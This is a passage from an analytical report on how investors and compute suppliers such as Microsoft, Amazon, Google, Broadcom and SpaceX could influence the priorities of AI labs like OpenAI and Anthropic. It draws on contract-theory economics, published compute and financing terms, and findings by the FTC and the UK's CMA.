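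This explains how a lab owned by a larger company can be independent in practice, at least while the parent's managers find its work hard to judge. But that independence isn't secure. Aghion and Tirole expect a superior to build a reputation for leaving subordinates alone mainly in matters of little consequence to her. Once the lab's models become central to the parent's products, the parent has more reason to learn about them and to intervene.

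The same reasoning can also apply to outside suppliers, although the model does not include them. If a lab's directors cannot judge how much compute the lab needs or how much harm a delay would do, they will tend to accept what the executives propose, even if the directors have every formal power. If the executives rely on a cloud company's account of what capacity will be available and when, that company gains some real authority without having a seat on the board.

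### When the company does badly

An investor's power can also depend on how well the company is doing. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies an investor who cares only about money and an entrepreneur who also values other things. For the founders of an AI lab, those could include the mission.

In Hart's example of the conflict, an entrepreneur gets 10% of a project's cash and personal satisfaction worth 100 from continuing it. If continuing wastes 200, the entrepreneur loses only 20 and carries on, although stopping would be better for the entrepreneur and investor combined. An investor in control would stop. If continuing wastes only 80, carrying on is better for the two combined, but the investor would still stop. So neither should always be in control. Aghion and Bolton's solution gives the investor control in circumstances where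 pursuing money does the least damage, and leaves it with the entrepreneur otherwise. They set the boundary so that the investor recovers the investment on average.

In practice, investors often gain control when a company does badly. Hart describes a study of 213 venture capital investments in which investors gained full control of companies that performed poorly and gave up most of their control rights in those that performed very well. The theory doesn't require this pattern, since a successful company may also need someone other than its founder to run it. Hart suggests that founders would have less reason to work for success if it could lead to their dismissal.

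An investor without votes may gain power over a lab that gets into financial trouble. Lenders who are not repaid can seize assets or push a company into bankruptcy. A lab that runs out of cash must also accept the terms of whoever will still fund it. If its investor is its main supplier, the lab has to ask the same company for money and for more time to pay its bills.

The model has one serious gap when applied to AI, which is that it counts the mission only as something the founder enjoys. If delaying a dangerous AI model protects millions of other people, neither the founder nor the investor counts that benefit. A division of control that is efficient for the two of them could still be bad for everyone else.

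### The amoral drift argument

Legal scholars have asked whether a lab can solve these problems with an unusual legal structure. Much of the debate starts from "amoral drift", which Hart and the economist Luigi Zingales described in 2017 as the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder plans to raise a clean company's profits by letting it pollute, and offers shareholders a good price. Many of them would prefer the company to stay clean, but each has too few votes to affect the outcome, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and let the company pollute before one is made. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

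The law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he concluded that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders but failed to guard against "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers to whom they had given shares or similar claims on profits. Workers on a plain salary and suppliers waiting for payment usually want a company to be stable, because they gain little when a gamble succeeds. Holding shares gives them a reason to favour such gambles. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also cripple the company by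 withdrawing their labour or their chips. The chapter suggests that this is why OpenAI's board could not keep Altman out after dismissing him, as employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs, but it acknowledges that this account is speculation.

It considers two remedies, tying employees' shares to safety results and borrowing through bonds that convert into shares if the founders abandon the mission. But safety is hard to measure, and some risks may appear only years after the shares have vested. There are also few investors who want to buy such bonds.

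The best reply comes from Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), which compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream company, formerly owned by Unilever. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), they warn that unelected directors can override the interests of the investors who supply the capital for the sake of a social mission. Fried and Reiter mean this as a criticism, but if they are right, a lab's mission has defenders whom investors cannot easily remove, and drift is not inevitable.

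Hart and Zingales themselves suggested preventing drift through protective charter clauses, shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also cites research on foundation-owned companies, most of them European, which found that they were fairly profitable and better able to preserve a mission. Scholars disagree about how long such arrangements last.

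The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Fried and Reiter focus on who has the legal right to decide, and the Harvard chapter on who can pressure a lab into reversing a decision. OpenAI's reversal in 2023 fits the chapter better, but it is a single case. Owning shares also does not reliably make employees push for profit. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used their leverage to get Brockman to drop a political donation. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, called the labs' mission structures "untested machinery".

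Even if drift is real, corporate investors may not be its main cause. Employees with valuable shares would want growth just as much if a pension fund had supplied the lab's money. Only the supplier part of the argument concerns corporate dependence.

### Why succession is the weak point

Many of the commitments that protect a lab's priorities are unwritten. A founder may have promised staff to delay a launch if tests go badly, or may have an understanding with an investor's chief executive that the investor will not interfere. The people who made these commitments keep them to protect their reputations. A successor to the founder made no such promises, loses less by dropping them and may not know about all of them. The same is true of a successor to the investor's chief executive.

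A contract cannot specify every future decision, so the nearest substitute is to choose the person who will make those decisions. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment as one way for a superior to bring a subordinate's aims closer to her own. A board can also choose a leader whose aims suit a supplier, without the supplier asking. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Hillman, Withers and Collins, 2009) lists executive succession among the five ways Pfeffer and Salancik expected organisations to reduce their dependence on others. A board worried about compute might prefer a candidate who gets on well with the main supplier, and that candidate would bring their own priorities to the job.

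Pfeffer and Salancik thought that people give executives too much credit for results and that a leader is often a symbol or a scapegoat, according to Talking About Organizations' *Resource Dependence Perspective*. If the lab still needs the same chips from the same company, a new leader faces the same pressure as the old one. Picking the new leader therefore shapes the lab's priorities only to the extent that the leader has room to choose them.

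### Five predictions

These theories lead to predictions that contracts, official records and the labs' own decisions could confirm or refute:

1. When a lab gains another major supplier, it should get better terms from the first one, at least on matters where the two want different things. If a lab with four suppliers concedes as much as a lab with one, the bargaining model is missing something, perhaps a demand that all four share.
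2. Investors should gain rights when a lab misses its targets or runs short of cash, and the lab should make more concessions on its priorities in those periods. A lab that kept an expensive safety policy through a cash shortage would count against this.
3. A parent company should intervene more in a lab it owns as the lab's models become more important to its main business. If the parent still left the lab alone after that, formal ownership would matter less than the theory of authority suggests.
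4. A lab's priorities should change more after an owner or investor has chosen its new leader than after an independent board has done so. Similar changes in both cases, or changes that began under the old leader, would point to another cause.
5. As employees' and suppliers' shares become more valuable, labs should choose income over mission more often, whatever their legal structure. A lab that repeatedly gave up large sums for its mission, and kept its leaders, staff and funding, would be strong evidence against amoral drift.

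## What the compute and financing contracts say

An investor or supplier could use a contract to gain power over a lab. Many of Anthropic's contract terms became public in October and November 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market for the first time. OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from the companies' own announcements.

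### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider through the Azure service. Further investments in 2021 and 2023 brought Microsoft's total commitment to about $13 billion. In return, Microsoft received a licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue, which was 20% according to Multibagg.

Unusually, Microsoft's licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when the company had built such a system. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology out of an investor's hands. It also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, because a declaration by the board would have ended Microsoft's rights to later models.

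In January 2025, when OpenAI announced a data centre project called Stargate with SoftBank and the software company Oracle, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply it. The two companies rewrote most of the other terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, and again in April 2026.

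| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | A right to part of the profits | About 27% of the shares, then worth about $135 billion | No change announced |
| Buying compute | Microsoft has first refusal | No first refusal; OpenAI commits $250 billion to Azure | No change announced |
| Selling OpenAI's models | Mainly through Azure | Access for software developers only through Azure until AGI | Through any cloud |
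| Microsoft's licence | To 2030, excluding AGI | Models and products to 2032, including after AGI | To 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | Until AGI | Until 2030 whether or not AGI arrives, with a cap on the total |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with an independent panel to verify it | No longer affects the payments |

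The October 2025 negotiation gave Microsoft an obvious opportunity for hold-up. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and it stood to lose $20 billion of SoftBank's money if it did not finish by the end of the year. Microsoft got shares, longer rights to OpenAI's technology and a very large cloud order, while OpenAI gained the freedom to buy compute from any provider. Judging by the public terms, Microsoft asked for commercial rights and did not interfere with OpenAI's research and safety decisions.

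In February 2026, Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in a deal that included a plan for OpenAI to use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. On 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the AGI terms in their contract had not changed. Two months later, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) reads as the end of the AGI clause.

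This fits the prediction that a lab gets better terms from its first supplier after it gains a second. But in return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and a declaration about AGI can no longer end the payments Microsoft receives. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now profits mainly as a large shareholder.

When the AGI clause was removed, OpenAI lost a bargaining tool and its nonprofit lost a way to keep advanced systems from Microsoft. The change also removed a bad incentive, because billions of dollars for both companies had depended on whether a particular model counted as AGI.

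The licence is the part of the agreement most closely connected to safety, because a company with its own rights to a model may be able to sell it when the lab that built it would rather wait. In its October 2025 announcement, Microsoft mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI but did not say who would set them.

Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's only large supplier, or its largest. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, which is not among OpenAI's main shareholders, and $250 billion is with Microsoft.

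### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's five largest known commitments are to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures for the three cloud providers from the amended filing of 2 November. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gives those for Broadcom and SpaceX. To measure how much each supplier relies on Anthropic's business, *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divides the yearly value of each supplier's contract by that supplier's revenue.

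| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | 2.1% |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | 39% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 63% |

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

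These terms restrict both sides. Anthropic cannot punish Google by moving its work to Amazon, because it would still owe Google the money. Google would have to break a contract worth at least $121 billion to stop serving Anthropic. Long contracts are a common remedy for hold-up, because while they last, a supplier has little power to demand extra concessions for capacity it has already sold.

A supplier has more leverage when a lab needs more compute than it ordered. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in early 2026, but its usage and revenue grew at an 80-fold annual rate. A lab in that position has to seek chips that its existing contracts don't guarantee.

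Fixed payments also make caution expensive, because Anthropic owes them even while it holds a model back. But a landlord with no interest in AI would probably ask for the same guarantee before building a data centre for one customer. Judged against a lab with neutral funding, this pressure comes mostly from the size of Anthropic's plans and less from who its suppliers are.

### Why the published totals differ

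Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $320 billion to $900 billion, because they cover different contracts at different dates.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by 30 June 2026 that had not yet begun |
| $417 billion | Deals starting in 2026 and 2027 and lasting between one and 20 years |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus an estimated $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
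| About $800 billion | A reading of all commitments in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the 2 November amendment |
| $900.9 billion | The same obligations in the 10 November amendment |

Forlini says Anthropic signed the $417 billion in deals on 31 December 2025. That date can't be right for most of its current contracts, since the agreements with Google, Amazon and SpaceX all date from 2026. The start dates and lengths look more like those in an accounting note on leases that a company has signed but not begun to use. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives the total for such leases at the end of June, so the higher $417 billion figure probably includes leases signed over the summer.

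Mowshowitz presumably reached the $800 billion figure by adding up separate deals, since Zinner notes that the October filing left the totals in its table of commitments blank. Anthropic filled in the table in November. The last of the six totals, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), best measures how much Anthropic has promised to pay. About $70.7 billion of it is due in the 12 months after September 2026.

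According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total came from agreements that could still be ended or had unmet conditions. Some suppliers, for instance, still had to find financing, sites or permits. The remaining amount, roughly $680 billion, was on firmer terms. The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

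Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the three cloud providers that invested in Anthropic, account for $276.2 billion, or about 31%, of its $895.4 billion in minimum payments. Anthropic owes the rest to other companies, the largest of which, Broadcom, also became an investor.

### Who can cut off the supply

Zinner's and AIStockWire's readings of the filing describe when Anthropic may leave Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Neither mentions a right for those three companies to stop service because they dislike what Anthropic does. Cloud contracts usually let the supplier suspend a customer for not paying or for breaking its usage rules, and Anthropic's may too.

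SpaceX has much more freedom to withdraw. Its agreements with Anthropic have initial periods that end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore lose this capacity as early as the spring of 2027. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic's entire bill for compute and infrastructure averaged about $3.3 billion a month between July and September 2026.

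Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that the short term was SpaceX's idea. In remarks that Parameter quotes, he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but said that SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* suggests that one reason would be to train Grok, the model made by SpaceX's own lab, xAI.

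Musk also claimed what looks like a safety condition, writing in May 2026 that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that SpaceX's press release did not mention this right and that it is unclear whether the contract does. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. If so, the head of a competing lab could use a safety condition to cut off a rival's compute.

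Once the initial periods end, SpaceX doesn't need that clause, because it can terminate with ordinary notice. Its main reason not to is financial. Anthropic's payments equal a large part of SpaceX's revenue, and dropping its largest AI customer over a disagreement would worry future customers. Roytburg quotes an investor, Gene Munster, who gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and thought the main risk was Musk changing his mind.

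A supplier could also withhold compute by delivering it late, without cancelling the contract. Anthropic has the right to drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, which saves it money but doesn't replace the missing compute. Data centres often open late for ordinary reasons, and Sean reports that Microsoft had told investors that some capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. If a cloud company gave its own AI products priority over Anthropic's, Anthropic might find it hard to tell this from a construction delay.

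### Why changing chips is expensive

Running an AI model involves multiplying large tables of numbers a huge number of times. Small programs called kernels control how a chip divides up those tables, where it stores each piece and when it passes results to other chips. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips differ in their memory, the number formats they handle best and how they connect to other chips of the same kind. A kernel tuned for one may run slowly on another or not run at all.

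A lab that switches therefore has to rewrite and tune this software, then check that its models still give the same answers. Mistakes can be hard to find. In August and September 2025, Claude had several faults at once. A misconfiguration on Anthropic's TPU servers put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and Anthropic traced some poor answers to a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

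Lower efficiency after a move adds to the cost. If a model did 20% less work per chip, the lab would need 25% more chips to serve the same customers (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). If chips cost the same, that would add roughly $2.5 billion to Anthropic's compute bill of $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The 20% figure is illustrative, and the loss could be larger at first and shrink as engineers improve the software.

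Anthropic has already paid much of this cost. Forlini describes a layer of software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says this layer took "years of significant investment to build". It can therefore move some work between suppliers far more easily than a lab that has used only one kind of chip, which should reduce what it has to concede in a dispute.

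Some of Anthropic's compute suppliers depend on the same underlying technology. According to Tom's Hardware, Google owns the TPU's design and software, while Broadcom turns the design into a chip that a factory can make. The chips Anthropic leases through Broadcom therefore rely on Google's technology, so Broadcom would not be a fully independent alternative if Anthropic fell out with Google. Microsoft and SpaceX both supply capacity based on Nvidia's chips.

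### Money that arrives in stages

Investors often pay a promised investment in parts, called tranches, and release each one only when the company meets stated conditions. These conditions are the most likely place to find an investor's wishes in writing.

An unofficial guide to Anthropic's shares put Google's April 2026 commitment at up to $40 billion, with $10 billion at once and $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. The targets concern revenue, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also gives $30 billion as the amount Google can tie to them. Zinner instead reads the prospectus as offering up to $20 billion after the first $10 billion, available on request until December 2030. Access to part of the money also depends on conditions in compute agreements with other companies.

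The $10 billion difference may come from Google's option to buy shares at the flotation, which would reduce the remaining funding by up to that amount. Google bought shares then, but Anthropic's announcement gives only a combined figure for seven buyers. Anthropic says its revenue has historically exceeded the targets. If revenue fell short, Google could defer the money when Anthropic would be most likely to need it.

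Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps. Zinner writes that the money becomes available as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity, but Cape Fear Advisors says in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon has to meet them, by delivering the compute. If so, a delay by Amazon could hold up both Anthropic's chips and its funding. According to AllMind, the offer expires 30 months after a liquidity event, such as a stock market listing.

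Broadcom promised up to $42 billion, but Anthropic never receives it as cash. Broadcom accepts notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent for its chips. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. If a note ran for five years, each $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow as follows:

9% a year: (1 + 0.09/4)^20 ≈ 1.56, so Anthropic would owe $1.56 billion

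13% a year: (1 + 0.13/4)^20 ≈ 1.90, so Anthropic would owe $1.90 billion

The higher rate fits the prediction that financiers gain power when a lab gets into difficulty. Anthropic also cannot use the notes to rent chips from anyone other than Broadcom.

Campbell and Pau report that Broadcom provided a financial backstop for a $35 billion chip order for Anthropic that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone helped fund. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying its rent, Broadcom might have to pay the lenders.

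Nvidia's investments have also come with purchases of its chips. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. The investment it agreed to in February 2026 was $30 billion. When Nvidia and Microsoft promised to invest in Anthropic in November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia's chips.

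In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, with $10 billion to come first and up to $30 billion by the end of the year. The total would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank completed the investment in December.

SoftBank's funding condition is the clearest known case of an investor's money depending on how a lab is organised. It probably made OpenAI more determined to restructure quickly. But SoftBank still paid after OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, so the condition did not lead to the outcome the plan's critics feared most. A pension fund investing $40 billion might have insisted on ordinary shares too, so the condition is weak evidence that SoftBank's particular interests changed OpenAI's priorities.

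### Conditions on safety, research and leadership

The published funding conditions concern revenue, compute capacity or legal structure, except that $35 billion of the money Amazon promised OpenAI depends on a stock-market listing or a technological milestone. None of them requires a lab to change its safety rules, abandon a line of research or replace a leader.

The technological milestone is the term most closely related to research direction, because a lab that needed money might choose projects that would reach it sooner. SoftBank's condition related to leadership only indirectly, because a company's legal structure affects who appoints its directors. Musk's statement about harm to humanity concerns safety, but SpaceX is a supplier to Anthropic and the statement may have no legal force.

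A commercial condition can still affect safety, even if the contract doesn't mention testing. Suppose Anthropic was slightly below a revenue target in its contract with Google in December, and its safety team wanted to test a model for another month. Releasing the model early could make billions of dollars available sooner. Google would have influenced the decision if a neutral funder would not have set such a target.

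This incentive looks weak for Anthropic now, because the company has been beating the targets and its flotation raised far more cash than Google was still offering. The incentive could become serious for a lab whose growth had slowed and whose other investors had lost interest.

### What a break would cost the investors

The contracts also contain limits on investors, and events since the contracts were signed have made some investors more dependent on the labs.

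Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and their agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, close to the 15% limit that the New York Times reported for Google in 2025. The caps protect Anthropic less reliably than the lack of votes does because, as Zinner notes, each investor can waive its own. Amazon held 14.6% after the flotation, so either it has waived its cap or the cap counts shares differently.

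Anthropic also has a great deal of cash. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It received about $91.6 billion, before fees, from the public offering on 20 November, and sold another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and TSMC. These amounts come to about $250 billion, ignoring fees and whatever it earned or spent between September and the offering.

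The $250 billion is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following year, and seven times the $35 billion that Google and Amazon were still offering in stages, on Zinner's figures. Anthropic could refuse the entire $35 billion and keep operating, which makes a threat to withhold it unconvincing. But $250 billion covers only a little over half of the $451.6 billion in commitments due before the end of 2030, so Anthropic will need high revenue or new investors within a few years.

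Cash does not solve a chip shortage. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says that Anthropic has more room for error than smaller labs because it uses several suppliers. He also distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is ready to use. In May 2026 Anthropic turned to SpaceX and added more than 300 megawatts within a month, but SpaceX happened to have a finished data centre that it no longer needed for training.

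The investors would also lose heavily if they damaged Anthropic. Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, after investing about $13 billion. If a public break reduced that value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than twice Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, which average $11 billion a year. Amazon's reported results have included gains from Anthropic's rising value, such as $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $50.5 billion in the second, so its shareholders would notice a fall.

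Paper values are uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on the same day that Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. But both figures are many times what Amazon paid.

These gains make Amazon less likely to cut Anthropic off. They also give Amazon a stronger interest in Anthropic's growth, because a long pause in releases could reduce the value of its stake. Google has the same two interests, and every supplier earns more if Anthropic needs more chips. Having several suppliers therefore does not protect Anthropic from their shared preference for growth.

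### The terms that remain private

Anthropic published its contracts with large parts blacked out. According to Rijo, the missing details include chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's. American securities rules let a company omit information that it treats as private and considers immaterial to investors. A rule on how soon a cloud company gets access to a new model, for example, could be immaterial to investors but still matter to a safety team.

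Anthropic's prospectus also does not name some business partners. Cape Fear Advisors compared it with the partners' own filings from 2026 and identified 18 relationships, only four of which were named in both companies' filings. Akamai, which hosts internet services, disclosed an $11.6 billion contract, but the prospectus does not name Akamai. The sections on principal shareholders and related parties cover only holders of voting shares, so they leave out Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting shares.

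OpenAI's contracts are even harder to examine, because most of the contract value that AIStockWire attributes to the company has no public cancellation terms. Outsiders don't know whether Oracle or Microsoft could stop supplying OpenAI at short notice, or what OpenAI would owe if it slowed down.

Even the full text of the contracts would not show informal pressure. The people who negotiate next year's chip supply also discuss product launches, and a cloud executive could say then that a delay would be unwelcome. Emails and testimony are more likely than contracts to record such remarks, and regulators and courts have obtained some of both.

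## What regulators and courts found in the companies' own documents

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) have ordered AI labs and their investors to hand over internal documents, and a federal court in California has heard executives testify under oath. The two agencies were investigating competition, and the court had to decide whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed a charity. None of them was trying to find out whether an investor had changed a lab's research or safety work, so their records contain only incidental evidence on that question.

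### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It used its power to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked for the partnership agreements, the reasons behind them, and information about product releases, oversight rights and the topics of regular meetings. The companies sent material until September 2024.

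The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports what its staff found but does not assess whether anyone acted illegally. It leaves out most of the names to protect confidential information, so a typical finding is that "at least one" cloud company had a certain right over a lab.

At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff thought such rights could let cloud companies influence the labs. They also said that the companies had used these rights to different extents, and that some rights had more potential than others to affect a lab's daily work. Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a director, Reid Hoffman, for more than three years.

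In at least one partnership, a contract term effectively required the lab to keep the models on its investor's cloud level with those it sold directly. The lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on that cloud, or attract customers to its own service with substantially better models. Under this term, a lab would need the cloud company's agreement to try out a risky model first on its own service, where it could watch users closely and withdraw the model quickly. The staff describe no case in which that happened. The influence comes from distribution as much as from investment, because a cloud company that sold the lab's models without owning any shares might demand such a term, while a pension fund that invested in the lab would have no reason to.

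The labs also promised to spend much of their investors' money on the investors' own clouds. According to press reports that the staff collected, Anthropic committed at least $3 billion to Google, which had invested $2.55 billion, and at least $4 billion to Amazon in connection with Amazon's first $4 billion investment. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud deals as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams made the two. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership.

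According to another internal document, a cloud company expected to recover the cost of its equipment even if the lab could not raise more money, and planned to resell the capacity or use it itself if the lab defaulted. While chips are scarce, that option gives the company more bargaining power over the lab than the size of the contract suggests.

Finally, the partnerships gave cloud companies sensitive information. Depending on the deal, they could see a lab's customer numbers, weekly revenue trends, model specifications and development methods. Some partnerships also placed engineers from one company inside the other. Such knowledge makes it easier for an investor to intervene. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In return, the labs received benefits such as technical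 help and discounts that were sometimes much larger than the advertised ones.

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said the findings showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in". Two other commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from its last main part, on possible effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson called that part speculation because the staff had spent less than a year studying only three partnerships. He advised people to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

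The dissent does not affect the contract terms above, because they come from a part of the study that both commissioners accepted. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that the study "leaves no doubt" that the cloud companies have significant roles in how AI products develop. She suggested that the agency might later examine whether contracts between cloud companies and labs include design requirements that restrict speech. Such requirements would directly influence what a lab builds, but she gave no example of a contract that includes them.

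### How the CMA measures influence

British merger law recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to affect another company's policy, for example by blocking proposals. De facto control is the ability to decide that policy in practice, even without a majority of the votes. A controlling interest is legal control. The CMA may review a deal when a company reaches one of these levels or moves up to a higher one.

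"Policy" here means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and commercial aims. This definition covers some of a lab's priorities, such as which products it releases and where. But an investor could persuade a lab to shrink its safety team without giving the CMA much reason to notice.

When the CMA decided the Anthropic cases, it could review a deal only if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. It also had to act within four months of the deal's completion or of the main facts becoming known. The CMA therefore closed most of its AI cases without deciding whether the partnership harmed competition.

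| Deal | Decision | Finding on influence | Why the CMA did not go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft had acquired a business | Cleared on the merits: Inflection had little presence in the UK |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Undecided | No jurisdiction: Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market share were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | No jurisdiction |
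| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | A high degree of material influence, but not control | No jurisdiction: Microsoft had not moved up a level |

According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, only the Inflection case was cleared on the merits. Microsoft had taken on Inflection's core team and gained access to its technology. The CMA had no objection because Inflection barely competed in Britain, so even a clearance on the merits is little evidence of independence.

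In January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether EU merger rules covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and the French competition authority began an inquiry the following month. Under EU merger law, the Commission can review a deal only if it gives the investor "decisive influence", a higher standard than material influence. An investor could therefore affect a lab's plans considerably through a deal the Commission has no power to review.

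### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after Altman returned as chief executive with Microsoft's support. It collected internal documents from both companies about those events, the negotiation of their 2023 contracts and how the partnership worked afterwards. It was investigating whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. Microsoft admitted having had material influence since 2019, but too much time had passed for the CMA to challenge that.

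The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. But it describes "a high degree of material influence", which Microsoft used to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims.

The CMA saw cases in which Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder "to exert considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had a reason to use its rights over the planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA thought the way Microsoft might have used one of these rights was consistent with a high degree of influence. The public terms of the restructuring deal raise a suspicion of hold-up, and this evidence supports it.

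The CMA also concluded that Microsoft's control over OpenAI's supply of compute let it put "significant pressure" on the company, which might weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently. The arrangement also limited how OpenAI could sell its models and work with companies that used other cloud providers.

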